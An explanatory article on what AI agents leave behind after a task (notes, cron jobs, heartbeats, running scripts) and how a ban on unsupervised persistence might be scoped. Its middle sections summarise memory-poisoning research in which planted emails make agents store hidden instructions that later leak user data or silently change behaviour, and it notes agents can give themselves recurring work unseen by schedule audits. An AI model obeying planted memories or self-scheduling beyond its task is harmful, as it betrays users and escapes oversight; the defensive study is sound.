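# Stored Data, Dormant Triggers and Running Processes: What AI Agents Leave Behind and What a Ban Should Cover

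## What can an AI agent leave behind when its task ends?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools, for example to type commands into a computer, open web pages or send email. What an agent sets up during a task may remain after the task ends. Its notes may still be in a folder, a timer may be due to start a program at nine tomorrow, and a script it launched may still be running. *Persistence* is the general term for any effect or capacity of an agent that outlasts the session or task that produced it.

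*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agentic AI, lists six kinds of persistence, including tasks that can pause and resume, saved skills, and credentials that stay valid after the original interaction. It recommends reporting persistence "object by object" and warns against inferring it from a phrase like "long-term agent". This matters for law as well as engineering because some people want to ban AI agents from persisting without supervision. Such a ban could start with leftovers that can initiate an action without a new human request, meaning an instruction a person gives for that specific action rather than one given earlier for a whole series. Whether that is a good place to start depends on how the leftovers work.

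Some of an agent's effects are already complete, like an email it sent or a ticket it bought. They may be regrettable, and stopping the agent does not reverse them, but they will not lead to further action. Leftovers that can lead to further action are harder to deal with. They fall into three kinds: stored data, dormant triggers and running processes.

### Why a model with no open session does nothing

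A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers. To use it, a program has to load the numbers into a computer's memory, supply some text and run the calculation that produces the next piece of text. Companies keep popular models loaded on servers around the clock, but the calculation for a user's task runs only when a program sends in that task's text.

For an agent, the program that does this is the *runtime*, the ordinary software around the model. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes its work step by step. The model generates text from its context window, the text it receives as input, which at the start holds instructions and earlier material. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, the runtime intercepts the request, carries it out (by running a shell command or opening a file, for example) and appends the result to the context window. The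 model then continues from the longer text. So when an agent "checks a price", the model writes a few words that name a command, and the runtime runs it.

A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, from being started to being closed. Once it closes, the runtime sends the model no more text for that task, and the model does no thinking in the background. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that outlive the session in which they began, states, "Between sessions, a bare LLM forgets everything." Agents make up for this with a *memory file*, stored text that the runtime gives the model at the start of each session.

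In operating systems, a *process* is a running program. *The Abstraction*, a textbook chapter (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), describes the program itself as "a lifeless thing" that sits on the disk until the operating system loads it into memory and begins to execute its instructions. An open web browser is a process, and so are an agent's runtime and any script that the runtime starts.

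### Content, a starting event and something that executes

Any action by a computer requires content that determines what to do, an event that determines when to do it, and a program already running that can respond to the event. Stored data, dormant triggers and running processes differ in how many of these they supply.

Stored data only supplies content. Zhang and colleagues list what a coding agent usually leaves: snapshots of files it has read, patches it has generated, intermediate results and tool output. Later sessions often read this data again, but the data cannot trigger that reading itself. As Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry state from one session to another, "state written but never read is inert". A saved password is also stored data, since it can open an account only when some program uses it.

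A dormant trigger combines content with an event that starts it. The oldest common example is a job for cron, the scheduler on Linux and similar systems. A *scheduler* is a program that holds a list of jobs and times and starts each job at its set time. *crontab(5)*, the manual page for the format (Vixie, 2012), summarizes an entry as "run this command at this time on this date". The entry is a single line of text in a file, so it looks like stored data, but another program routinely reads that file. According to *cron(8)* (Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues, 2013), the scheduler examines every stored list and checks whether each job is due in the current minute. The operating system keeps the scheduler running, so a job can start long after the agent that wrote the line has stopped.

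A *webhook* is an address that starts a program whenever another service sends it a message, rather than at a scheduled time. GitHub's *About webhooks* describes how this works on GitHub, which hosts software projects. A user specifies an address and the events of interest once, and GitHub then sends a request to that address each time one of those events occurs. The request has no effect unless someone keeps a server running at that address to receive it.

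Either sort of trigger can start a plain program or an agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers scheduled tasks. Each has a saved prompt, the projects and accounts it may use, and one or more triggers: a schedule, a web address or an event on GitHub. The open-source assistant OpenClaw also has a scheduler. Its documentation page *How automations work* places the scheduler in the Gateway, the assistant's long-running runtime, "not inside the model". If the Gateway is down, no schedule fires. Some runtimes have a *heartbeat*, a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals to look for work. The default interval is thirty minutes in the design that Xu and colleagues describe. In all of these systems, the model is idle until something outside it opens a session.

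*Synergy* (2026), which presents an agent built to stay present over time, makes a similar distinction from a designer's perspective. It notes that an agent that vanishes between calls may still keep data, but that scheduled items move persistence "from passive storage toward active upkeep". This is a fair description of what a trigger adds, although the upkeep still depends on a scheduler that someone keeps running.

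A running process has all three ingredients. Its instructions are already in memory, its own code determines when the next step happens, and the computer is executing it. This is true even when it appears to do nothing. A script that pauses for ten minutes between steps is, in the textbook's terms, blocked, meaning the operating system sets it aside until the pause ends and then makes it ready to run again. Unlike a scheduled job, it needs no separate program to launch it, but the computer must stay on.

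Researchers often classify agents differently. Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if durable state from earlier interactions shapes what it does now, whether or not it runs continuously. By this definition, an agent that runs only when its user calls it is always-on if it remembers last month's interactions, while a program that runs day and night but wipes its state after every request is not. The definition suits their subject, which is how to govern what agents remember, but it groups agents that can act unasked with agents that wait for a user. Ding and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that a scheduled or continuously running agent raises the question of when it should act on its stored state at all, while for an agent that waits for its user, the question is whether old state still authorizes the current action.

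### A ticket price, watched until Friday

Suppose that on a Monday in December a woman named Ana asks an agent on her laptop to watch the price of a train ticket until Friday and to tell her if it falls below 60 euros. The agent can use the laptop's command line. By the time it reports back, it has left three things. (One of the last two would have done the job. The agent in the example is overzealous so that the cases can stand side by side.)

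The agent has left a notes file with the route, the limit of 60 euros, Monday's price and the words "check every hour until Friday". It has also added a line to Ana's list of cron jobs. The line begins with `0 * * * *`, which means the start of every hour, followed by the name of a small program that looks up the price and prints a message if it is low. Cron mails Ana whatever the program prints. The agent has also left a script running that looks up the price, waits ten minutes and repeats.

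On Monday evening Ana closes the agent's window, which ends the session, and the notes file remains. Her price watch is still unfinished. *Work Agents* (2026) calls this an "open responsibility", meaning work that remains due even when no agent is running. But the notes can't lead to a price check until a person or a program opens them.

The cron job still runs at the next full hour, because cron has no link to the session in which the agent wrote the line. Claude Code, by contrast, has a scheduler that runs inside the session. Anthropic's documentation states that its jobs fire only while Claude Code is running and idle, so closing the terminal stops them. When the user resumes the session, Claude Code restores the jobs that have not expired. A local task in Anthropic's desktop app needs no open session, but Anthropic notes that it fires only while the app is open and the computer is awake.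 The cloud version runs on Anthropic's own machines and continues when the laptop is shut. Whether a scheduled job can still run after the agent's session ends therefore depends on where the scheduler is and who keeps it running.

What happens to the script depends on how the agent launched it and how the runtime cleans up. If Ana resumes a Claude Code session, commands that were running in the background when it ended do not restart automatically. A scheduled OpenClaw run can end while a command it started is still running, and the command's later exit does not wake the agent. *Richard* (2026), a voice assistant for phones, does not cancel background tasks when a session ends, because they are meant to outlast the conversation. Suppose Ana's agent detached the script from the session, so it too keeps running.

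On Monday night, two programs are looking up train fares, and neither uses a language model. If the agent had written a cron line that starts the agent itself, a new session would open every hour, with the notes file as its briefing. Ana makes no new request in either case, because she asked for the whole series on Monday. Anthropic likewise treats the saved prompt for a cloud task as the assignment, but not as the user's approval for actions during the run, because it is not live input from her.

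**The laptop restarts.** On Wednesday an update reboots the laptop. The notes survive because they are on the disk. The cron line survives too, and the operating system starts cron again at boot, so the hourly lookups resume automatically. If the laptop was off at four o'clock, cron skips that lookup, because it only checks whether a job is due now. OpenClaw's job definitions also survive a restart, because it stores them in a database. It reschedules overdue agent jobs instead of running them all at startup.

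A scheduled task that survives a restart may still not run afterwards. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a test in which a coding agent's scheduled task persisted but did not fire in headless mode, where the agent runs without its interactive window, because no host would act on the stored record.

The reboot ended the looping script because a running process exists only in memory and the processor's registers, and a reboot clears both. The file containing the script's code is still on the disk, so what was a running process is now only stored data. A one-line cron entry marked `@reboot` would have restarted the script, because cron runs such entries once after every start of the machine.

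If the agent had used a webhook instead, the subscription would be stored on the railway company's server, so rebooting Ana's laptop would not affect it. But no program would have been running to receive messages that arrived during the restart.

The end date in the notes file, "until Friday", is stored text and has an effect only if a running program checks it. When Friday passes, no process stops, because the note wasn't keeping one running. The file goes out of date, and the risk is that a later session will read it and assume the watch is still in effect.

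Cron has no field for an end date. Its five time fields cover minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, so Ana's line matches every hour of Saturday just as it did on Friday. The agent could have limited the line to 7–11 December, but cron has no field for the year, so the job would run again next December. To end the job for good, someone has to delete the line, or the program has to delete it once the date has passed. If the program only checked the date and quit, cron would still start it every hour indefinitely.

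Other schedulers put a time limit on recurring jobs. Claude Code deletes a session's recurring jobs seven days after they are created, which Anthropic describes as a bound on how long a forgotten loop can run. If Ana's watch were set up on Monday, it would end the following Monday, three days late. OpenClaw normally removes one-time jobs after they succeed, and Anthropic's cloud tasks switch off after a one-time run.

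A script can stop on time if its author wrote an end date into the loop. Otherwise it runs until someone kills it or the machine goes down. Ana's machine went down on Wednesday, which ended her script two days early. Her cron job will keep running until someone notices it.

| What the agent left | What starts the next action | What must be running | Does it survive a reboot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file (stored data) | A person or program that opens the file | Whatever reads it | Yes |
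| Hourly cron job (dormant trigger) | The clock | The scheduler, which the operating system keeps running | Yes, and it resumes unaided |
| Looping script (running process) | Its own code | The script itself | No; only its code stays on the disk |

Anyone who wants to ban unsupervised AI persistence has to decide which of these rows the ban should cover. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a user's wish that the agent be gone after the task, with its access, scheduled jobs and entry points removed, from the weaker wish that it may stay but not start anything unasked. A rule based on the weaker wish would let Ana's agent keep its notes but stop the cron job and the script. A ban on everything that outlasts a session would also remove the notes.

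## When does a stored file or memory entry act like an instruction?

Ana's notes file contains the words "check every hour until Friday". They are phrased like an order, and a model that read them on Thursday might well carry them out. Whether any model reads them depends largely on where the agent saved them.

### Three routes into the context window

Of the routes by which stored text reaches a model, the least likely is a file that the agent opens on request. Claude Code keeps its detailed notes in topic files, one memory to a file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the runtime does not load these at startup, and the model opens one with its ordinary file tools when it needs the information. Ana's notes are in the same position if the agent left them in a project folder. If she asks how the ticket is doing, the agent will probably look for them. If she asks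 about anything else, the file stays shut. (Some files get in on the back of others. A project can have a rule that applies only to certain files, and Claude Code loads the rule when the model reads a file that matches.)

A stored entry can also reach the model because it resembles the user's new message. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) breaks this process into stages. Software takes in the conversation and either cuts it into chunks or has a language model summarize it as short facts. In the common design, it then converts each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the user writes a new message, the software converts that too, finds the stored pieces with the closest vectors and adds them to the model's input, without the user naming any of them. Omri and colleagues capped this at ten entries per question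 in their own tests. In January, Ana could ask about hotels in the same city, and the software might also retrieve the December ticket watch, especially since many of these systems keep adding entries and never delete any.

A stored file acts most reliably like an instruction when the runtime inserts it into every session. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md, which holds the user's instructions, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, an index of notes that the model writes for itself. In the design that Xu and colleagues describe, the runtime adds the memory file without showing the user. *Ring-0 by Default* compares such files to autostart entries, which list the programs a computer launches when it starts, and reports that all three agents tested could rewrite their own files of this kind.

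A memory file loads at startup, as an autostart entry does, but it has a weaker effect because the model only reads the file, whereas the computer runs the autostart entry. Anthropic describes memory files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will follow them. If two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, Anthropic recommends a hook, a shell command that the runtime executes regardless of what the model decides.

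So the same five words can be unlikely to reach a model, likely to reach it when the conversation turns to travel, or certain to reach it every time. They can also move between files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes daily notes that the agent mostly finds by searching, and a MEMORY.md that loads at the start of a session. Over time the agent distils the daily notes into MEMORY.md. An optional feature called "dreaming" does this on a schedule, scoring notes partly by how often searches have recalled them and promoting those that score high enough. Claude Code also moves text the other way. When MEMORY.md nears its size limit, the runtime prompts the model to move detail out of it. If a law classified leftover text by file name on the day the agent finished, the classification would soon be out of date.

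### Reading and executing

In ordinary computing, reading a file and executing it are separate operations. A text file that contains a command to erase a disk is harmless in an editor, which only displays it. The command takes effect when someone passes the file to a program that executes commands. Cron runs commands from lines of text, but only lines in its own lists, so it would not run the same line in Ana's notes.

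Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) explain in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a computer keeps code and data in one shared memory, which let attackers write data that the processor then ran as code. Engineers knew of the problem in the 1970s and took roughly three decades to contain it. One remedy, from 2003, was a hardware marking for regions of memory that the processor must not execute.

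A language model has no comparable marking. It converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector using a single table, so "delete" gets the same vector whether it came from the developer, the user or a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues write, "Once embedded, their types are erased." The model has to infer from context where the words came from and whether to act on them.

They also derive a limit on how well anyone could make that inference from the model's internal representations. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The best possible classifier then errs with probability

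½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 if they are identically distributed to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the error is 5 percent, and it reaches zero only at 1. For single words the overlap is obvious, since instructions and data use the same vocabulary. For the later layers of a model, which take the surrounding text into account, the paper assumes an overlap and does not prove one. The result therefore rules out a guarantee, given that assumption, but it doesn't tell us how often a well-trained model will go wrong. An attacker, however, can choose the text and keep trying until the model errs.

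Developers try to mark the boundary with delimiters and labels such as "untrusted document". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". Even a perfect boundary would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instruction, for example by supplying a wrong value that the agent passes to a tool. If someone changed the limit in Ana's file from 60 euros to 600, every later session that trusted the file would get the job wrong, even if the file contained no instruction.

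The limit that Pant and colleagues derive does not apply to some designs. One uses separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text. In another, a program outside the model controls tool use, and one of the experiments below tried something similar.

### Planting a memory and waiting

*Prompt injection* means placing text where an agent will read it, so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. Without memory, the injected text is gone when the session closes. In 2026, several groups tested what happens if the agent saves the text before then.

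In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text survives a memory system's routine maintenance. Their agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, first did errands that led them to a poisoned web page, then did twenty unrelated tasks. In one memory design, a sliding window that keeps the newest text and drops the oldest, ordinary injections vanished once the window had filled. The researchers' injection was still present at every step because it induced the agent to bring it back into the window each time.

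Their other design searched a database of 3,000 entries. The researchers wrapped the planted text in sentences on many common subjects, so that it would resemble almost any question. About 240 copies ended up in the database, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections, and when the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 of them were malicious. This took 300 baited tasks, so the figures describe a flooded memory, not the effect of a single exposure. The attack succeeded about 77 percent of the time when memory held the raw history, but only about 3 to 15 percent when a model had first condensed it into reflections or lessons. Warnings in the prompt helped much less, leaving success above 60 percent.

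In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a single email was enough to make a simulated email assistant save a hidden instruction. The assistant then went through 100 harmless sessions before the user raised a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The attack counted as a success if the assistant emailed the user's details to the attacker.

| Memory design | What the model receives | Success, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success, GPT-5-mini |
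|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | As much recent history as fits | 100% | 60% |
| Search over chunks of conversation | The 8 closest chunks | 85% | 80% |
| Search over extracted facts (the Mem0 software) | The 10 closest facts | 80% | 85% |
| Explicit list of facts about the user | The whole list, at every turn | 85% | 15% |

The model is most certain to read a stored entry when memory is an explicit list, yet with GPT-5-mini this design had the lowest attack success rate. A plausible reason is that text gets onto the list only if the model calls a tool to save it. The rates also reflect a determined attack, in which a search program refined each email for up to 40 rounds against a copy of the assistant. When Das and colleagues reused the GPT-5-mini emails against the larger GPT-5 without refining them again, the success rate was 70 percent with chunk search, 35 percent with the sliding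 window, 5 percent with the explicit list and zero with Mem0.

They also suggest why text may carry more weight once it is stored in memory than it did in the email. Their runtime puts memories into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and model makers train models to give that prompt more weight than tool output. A defence that scans incoming mail won't catch the text at that stage. Claude Code's design is a little more cautious because it delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt.

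Das and colleagues tried four defences, each of which reduced the assistant's usefulness, measured on seven kinds of harmless task. The figures here are for Gemini with chunk search, where the undefended assistant averaged 99 percent on those tasks. Saving only what the user typed cut the attack's success rate from 85 to 5 percent, but the assistant then mostly failed to recall its own earlier advice. Saving nothing from any session in which the assistant had read the inbox also cut the success rate to 5 percent, but lowered the task average to 71 percent. Limiting each entry to 80 characters left the success rate at 30 percent, and the limit made no difference on the explicit list.

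The fourth defence lets the agent save and retrieve anything but restricts its tools. The runtime labels everything the agent saves after reading outside mail. If a later session retrieves a labelled entry, the runtime refuses to send any email in that session. Attack success fell to zero in every reported configuration, because the check does not depend on whether the model was fooled. The drawback is that the agent can't read a message and then answer it unless a person steps in. The guarantee also fails if tainted text gets into an unlabelled entry.

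Both of these studies used agents that the researchers had built for the purpose. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked personal agents that people install, including OpenClaw. A real mail server delivered one malicious email among harmless ones. The attack succeeded if the email made the agent save a false fact or preference, the agent's visible reply gave no hint of it, and the false memory changed the agent's behaviour in a new session.

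Across 56 test cases, the full sequence worked 87.5 percent of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when a scheduled background run read the mail, and 75 percent when the user had asked the agent to read it. With Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's kit for building agents, the rates were 71.4 and 48.2 percent, respectively. Crude handwritten injections failed every time against both models. A language model that the researchers had trained for this purpose wrote the successful emails.

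During that training, an email received the full score for getting its text into an always-loaded file and only a fifth as much for getting it into a note that depends on retrieval, since such a note might never be retrieved. Yet when the researchers replaced OpenClaw's files with Mem0's searchable database, the background rate barely changed, at 85.7 percent. The test question always related to the false memory, so a search was likely to find it, which may explain the result.

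Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put each of 200 candidate memories directly into an agent's store and asked the related question. They kept the 108 that produced the intended bad behaviour, so the high success rates apply to memories already known to work. The other 92 did not produce that behaviour, even though they were in the store.

Software that screens incoming mail missed about 92 percent of the malicious emails. It worked much better for the user to tell the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken, which cut the attack's full success rate on OpenClaw from 75 to 1.8 percent. The agent still saved the false memory in about two thirds of cases, but it usually revealed the attack in its reply.

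### Is stored data inert?

Ding and colleagues remark that state nobody reads is inert, which is true almost by definition. But whether state is inert depends as much on what reads it as on the data itself. A file that a runtime loads every morning is inert only between loads.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on this because it measured storage, retrieval and action separately. The researchers planted one text in the output of one tool and followed it through later tasks in five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of the systems stored the text in some form in at least about 98 percent of runs. The text was retrieved in 33 to 90 percent of later tasks, depending on the system. When it was retrieved, the agent acted on it about 23 percent of the time in four systems and 14 percent in the fifth. In the system that retrieved it most often, the chance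 that the agent would act on it in any later task was therefore about one in five (0.90 × 0.23).

Those figures are for text that nobody had tuned to the memory system. Tuning raised the share of retrievals that led to action to between 29 and 64 percent. But when the store already held about 50 harmless conversations, retrieval fell to between 5 and 44 percent, and the agent carried out the planted instruction in at most about 5 percent of later tasks. In one run that the researchers inspected, the store held the planted text word for word, but the search returned only facts that left it out, so the text was fully inert, at least for that question.

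But a 5 percent chance per task adds up over many tasks. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success in twenty tasks would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The system with the 5 percent rate had at least one success in 45 percent of its runs, which is lower because the successes were concentrated in the same runs. After reading the text, later sessions in all five systems also wrote it into new entries or into old ones that had been clean, so deleting the original would not always have removed it.

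A good reply to the objection is that a file cannot cause itself to be read, however often it is read. The planted email in *Trojan Hippo Bench* did nothing through 100 sessions, and it would have done nothing through a thousand if the user had never mentioned money or health. A model's weights are inert stored data in the same sense. Also, Claude Code automatically loads only a short list of instruction and memory files, which does not include a task's patches, logs and intermediate results. This suggests that most of what an agent leaves behind is not loaded automatically, though it is not based on a count of actual leftovers.

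This reply seems right about ordinary files, but memory files are a harder case. In the *Trojan Hippo* tests, the user opened the session and asked for help with taxes, but nobody asked the assistant to email a stranger. So a planted memory can lead to an action without a new human request for it, although a person still had to open the session. Xu and colleagues compared planted memories with planted wake-up tasks in agents that have a heartbeat, a timer that opens sessions. In such agents, a planted memory can take effect without a person opening a session. If the timer were removed, a person would again have to open the session, which is a reason for a ban to cover the timer and not the file.

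A memory file may still be worth checking when a task ends. This is easy in Claude Code, because the files are plain text and a single command lists them. The program's routine cleanup deletes old session transcripts but not memory files, so someone has to remember to check them. They stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them.

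## How does a dormant trigger start an agent when nobody has asked?

A heartbeat, a message from another service, a restart of the computer or another agent's output can each open a session without a person asking for it.

### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger has a condition, a payload that it releases when the condition is met, credentials that the payload can use, and a host that monitors the condition.

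The condition is often a time. OpenClaw's scheduler accepts a single date, a fixed interval or a cron expression, and it can also fire once when a command it is watching exits. A ChatGPT task that responds to Gmail can be limited to messages from one sender or with a certain subject, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

An OpenClaw job carries exactly one payload, which may be a shell command, a prompt or a line of text. A shell command runs without a model, while a prompt starts one. A line of text joins a queue in the agent's main session and stays there until something wakes the agent, so on its own it is closer to stored data than to a trigger.

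Credentials are the tokens and linked accounts that let the payload do anything outside its own program. Claude Code's cloud tasks use the user's own accounts, so a commit carries the user's GitHub name and a Slack message appears to come from the user. Anthropic gives each new task read and write access to every service the user has connected, and leaves the user to remove the ones the task doesn't need. If the GitHub connection lapses, the task skips its runs and turns off after 72 hours. Revoking a credential can therefore stop a scheduled task even if everyone has forgotten about it.

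The host is the program that checks whether a trigger's condition has been met. Anthropic's desktop app checks its list of triggers once a minute. Solace's *Scheduling Tasks (Experimental)* explains that in Agent Mesh, a system for running a company's agents, the process that serves the web interface also holds the schedule and starts the tasks.

Removing any of these parts stops the action, at least for a while. For example, Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, has an emergency stop at the host. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, one command pauses all scheduled starts. Runs already in progress continue, and work that came due during the pause starts once someone lifts it.

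### Clocks, events, start-up and other agents

Schedulers differ most in how they handle missed runs. Cron skips them. When Anthropic's desktop app opens or the computer wakes, the app runs each task that missed a slot in the past seven days, but only once. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9 in the morning might run at 11 at night. Agent Mesh runs a missed task only if it is less than ten minutes late. A late run can change what a prompt does. "Review today's commits", for example, covers more of the day at 11 at night than at 9 in the morning.

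An outside event can start an agent at a moment that somebody else picks. ChatGPT tasks can respond to new Gmail messages, Slack posts and activity on GitHub. OpenClaw can watch a Gmail inbox too, and its Gateway starts the watcher at boot and keeps renewing it. If a task responds to any new mail, a stranger who knows the address can set it off. OpenAI limits event-triggered tasks to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across a user's account. (Since 30 × 24 is 720, the daily limit adds nothing to the hourly one.)

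Some events that start an agent also send it text. For example, another program can start a Claude Code cloud task by calling the task's web address when a server's error rate crosses a threshold, and can attach the alert to the call. The model might then trace the fault and draft a fix before any engineer has seen the alert. Anthropic labels the attached text as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. As with other such labels, this works only if the model follows the instruction.

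Machine start-up usually triggers an agent through its host. A user can install Hermes's gateway as a service that the operating system starts at boot. The gateway then finds the jobs that are due and restores any active heartbeats without waiting for a new chat message. By contrast, a local task in ChatGPT needs the desktop app to be running, according to OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*.

One agent can also start another. Hermes lets a scheduled job deliver its output to a second agent on the same machine, which receives it as an incoming message, does whatever needs doing and replies in its own chat. Each delivery takes the second agent a full turn. The person who set up the first job may have intended a morning report, but the second agent, which has its own tools, receives that report as an instruction.

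### One cycle of a heartbeat

Suppose Ana's agent is OpenClaw, and instead of using cron, it wrote this line in a file called HEARTBEAT.md: "Check the ticket price until Friday, and tell Ana if it falls below 60 euros." The file is the agent's checklist for its heartbeat, which runs every thirty minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models.

When the timer in the Gateway comes due at two o'clock, the Gateway checks whether to run the heartbeat before calling a model. It skips the heartbeat outside any active hours that Ana has set, or if the checklist has only blank lines, headings or comments. If the agent is busy, it postpones the heartbeat. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* consists of comments, so if a user leaves it unchanged, the timer comes due but no model starts. Once the user adds a line of actual text, the heartbeat can call a model. Deleting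 the file doesn't prevent this, because if there is no checklist, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do.

Ana's line is real text, so the Gateway prepares the model's input. By default the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so the input includes the earlier conversation and can reach about 100,000 tokens. A fresh session would need 2,000 to 5,000. The Gateway then adds a fixed prompt at the end, with instructions to read the checklist, follow it strictly and leave old tasks from earlier chats alone. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply HEARTBEAT_OK.

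OpenClaw sends this prompt "verbatim as the user message". A chat model's input is divided into labelled turns, and developers train models to treat the user's turn as a request to fulfil. Ana has typed nothing, but the Gateway has put its own text where her message would go. The model gets some indication of this, since its standing instructions normally include a section on heartbeats, and the Gateway marks the run internally. Hermes also puts its prompt in the user's turn. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes it as a plain user-role message, which the gateway inserts only between turns. Anthropic's rule that a cloud task's saved prompt can't count as approval distinguishes saved text from approval the user gives at the time, which the user label alone does not do.

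The model reads the checklist and requests a price lookup, which the runtime carries out. The fare is 71 euros, so the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK. The Gateway removes that text and drops the reply if no more than 300 characters remain. If the fare had been 58 euros, the model would have written an alert. OpenClaw does not forward heartbeat replies to an outside channel by default, so the alert would have reached Ana's phone only if she had chosen one. OpenClaw's web chat also hides heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgements, although the transcript can still contain them. The agent can therefore take a full turn and use tools while leaving little for its user to notice.

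Unless Ana has set a different limit, the turn can last up to ten minutes. Then the session goes idle until half past two.

On Saturday this arrangement does better than the cron job, because a model that reads "until Friday" may well recognize that Friday has passed and stay quiet. But it can do no more than that, and the timer will keep waking it every half hour until someone changes the checklist or turns the heartbeat off.

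The checklist can also contain a timetable. If Ana or the agent adds a `tasks:` block, in which each entry has a name, an interval and a prompt, the Gateway parses it and passes on only the entries that are due. The block then works much like cron's list. HEARTBEAT.md is an ordinary file, and OpenClaw's documentation suggests asking the agent to edit it, or adding a line to the heartbeat prompt so that the agent updates a stale checklist without being asked. An agent that can write to this file can give itself recurring work without registering a new job, so a count of registered schedules would show the same single timer before and after the task.

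Another version of OpenClaw's documentation describes the heartbeat as an ordinary job that its owner can inspect, edit or delete. Restarting the Gateway does not restore a deleted heartbeat. This makes the heartbeat easier to audit, though the job still prompts the model to consult a checklist.

### A fixed script or a model that decides

If a user asks the agent Hermes to send a message whenever the computer's memory is more than 85 percent full, Hermes writes a short script and schedules it to run every five minutes. The script then runs without a model. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's AI news, Hermes schedules a prompt instead, and each run starts a model that chooses what to read and what to report.

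A fixed script can still surprise its author because its surroundings change. If Ana's script bought the ticket when the fare fell below 60 euros, it would buy another every hour while the fare stayed that low, unless its author had made it record the purchase. Changes to the user's setup can also cause surprises. Hermes lets a job send its output to every chat service the user has connected, and it draws up the list when the job fires, so an alert set up in March can start appearing in a channel that the user connected in June.

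Fixed scripts can also run with fewer restrictions than an agent. OpenClaw's scheduled commands run inside the Gateway and aren't subject to the agent's approval prompts or tool limits. Only an administrator can create one, which is sensible because few checks remain afterwards.

A model given the same ticket task would probably stop once it found the first confirmation email. It might also book a cheap bus instead, if it had a way to pay. The author gives the model a goal and some tools, and the model works out the steps at run time from whatever it finds, including text that an attacker has planted.

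Microsoft presents this freedom as the main attraction of scheduled tasks in its site reliability engineering (SRE) agent, which looks after a company's cloud systems. A user writes a sentence or two, perhaps asking it to review the health of certain applications, and the agent plans its own approach on each run. In its documentation, Microsoft stresses that this is different from "a cron job running a script". The agent might connect yesterday's software release to today's errors, or work out that storage will run out in three days, although nobody specified either check. The user can choose a Review mode or an Autonomous mode. For Autonomous mode, Microsoft provides an acknowledgement that covers the model's limits, the user's responsibilities and liability.

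The model may change between runs. A Hermes job runs on whichever model is the default when it fires, unless the user has fixed one, so changing the default changes the behaviour of every job without a fixed model at its next run. OpenAI's *Automations*, which covers the coding agent Codex, advises users to try a prompt by hand before scheduling it and to review the first few outputs. These checks are worthwhile, but they test the prompt only with the model and conditions at the time.

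The text of a trigger doesn't always show whether it starts a fixed script or an agent. A cron line that runs `check.sh` is a fixed script only if nothing inside `check.sh` starts an agent, and OpenClaw has instructions for starting its agent from the system's cron. Hermes also supports triggers that first run a script to check whether to run the model. Anyone classifying a trigger has to follow the command to the last program it starts.

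### Who can create a schedule

In most of these products, a user can describe a schedule in ordinary conversation and the agent sets it up. Microsoft's agent accepts tasks through its web portal or in chat. ChatGPT turns "Let me know when my package is delivered" into an hourly check of the user's mail.

Other schedules result less directly from a person's request. Codex can create automations when a user asks, but skills can also create them. A skill is a saved set of instructions that the agent loads for a certain kind of work. For example, a skill for looking after a proposed code change could set up a recurring check that also fixes problems reviewers raise. In an example from Docker, the developer gives the agent standing instructions to check for changes every 15 minutes, and the agent calls the scheduling tool itself.

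Claude Code has a command, `/loop`, that repeats a prompt while a session stays open. If the user gives no interval, the model decides after each round when to wake next, between one minute and one hour later, and displays its reason. If the user gives no prompt either, Claude Code supplies one that covers unfinished work, the current code change and then general clean-up. A user who types only `/loop` has asked for something, but has left the agent to decide when to act and much of what to do. Anthropic has made stopping the default. If the model neither schedules another round nor ends the loop, Claude Code wakes it once more after about 20 minutes and then stops.

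OpenAI's help page has an entry for users who received a weekly finance update that they did not create. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may add the task automatically. It is hard to say whether asking for a series of runs counts as asking for each one, but these users agreed to connect an account and may never have asked for the series.

Several vendors stop scheduled runs from scheduling more runs. By default, Hermes doesn't give these runs its scheduling tool, to prevent runaway loops, but users can change this. The managed agents in Lens' *Scheduled Operations* can't create or delete tasks from within a task. In Anthropic's desktop app, a task can change its own schedule or prompt only if the user starts the run by hand and approves the call each time.

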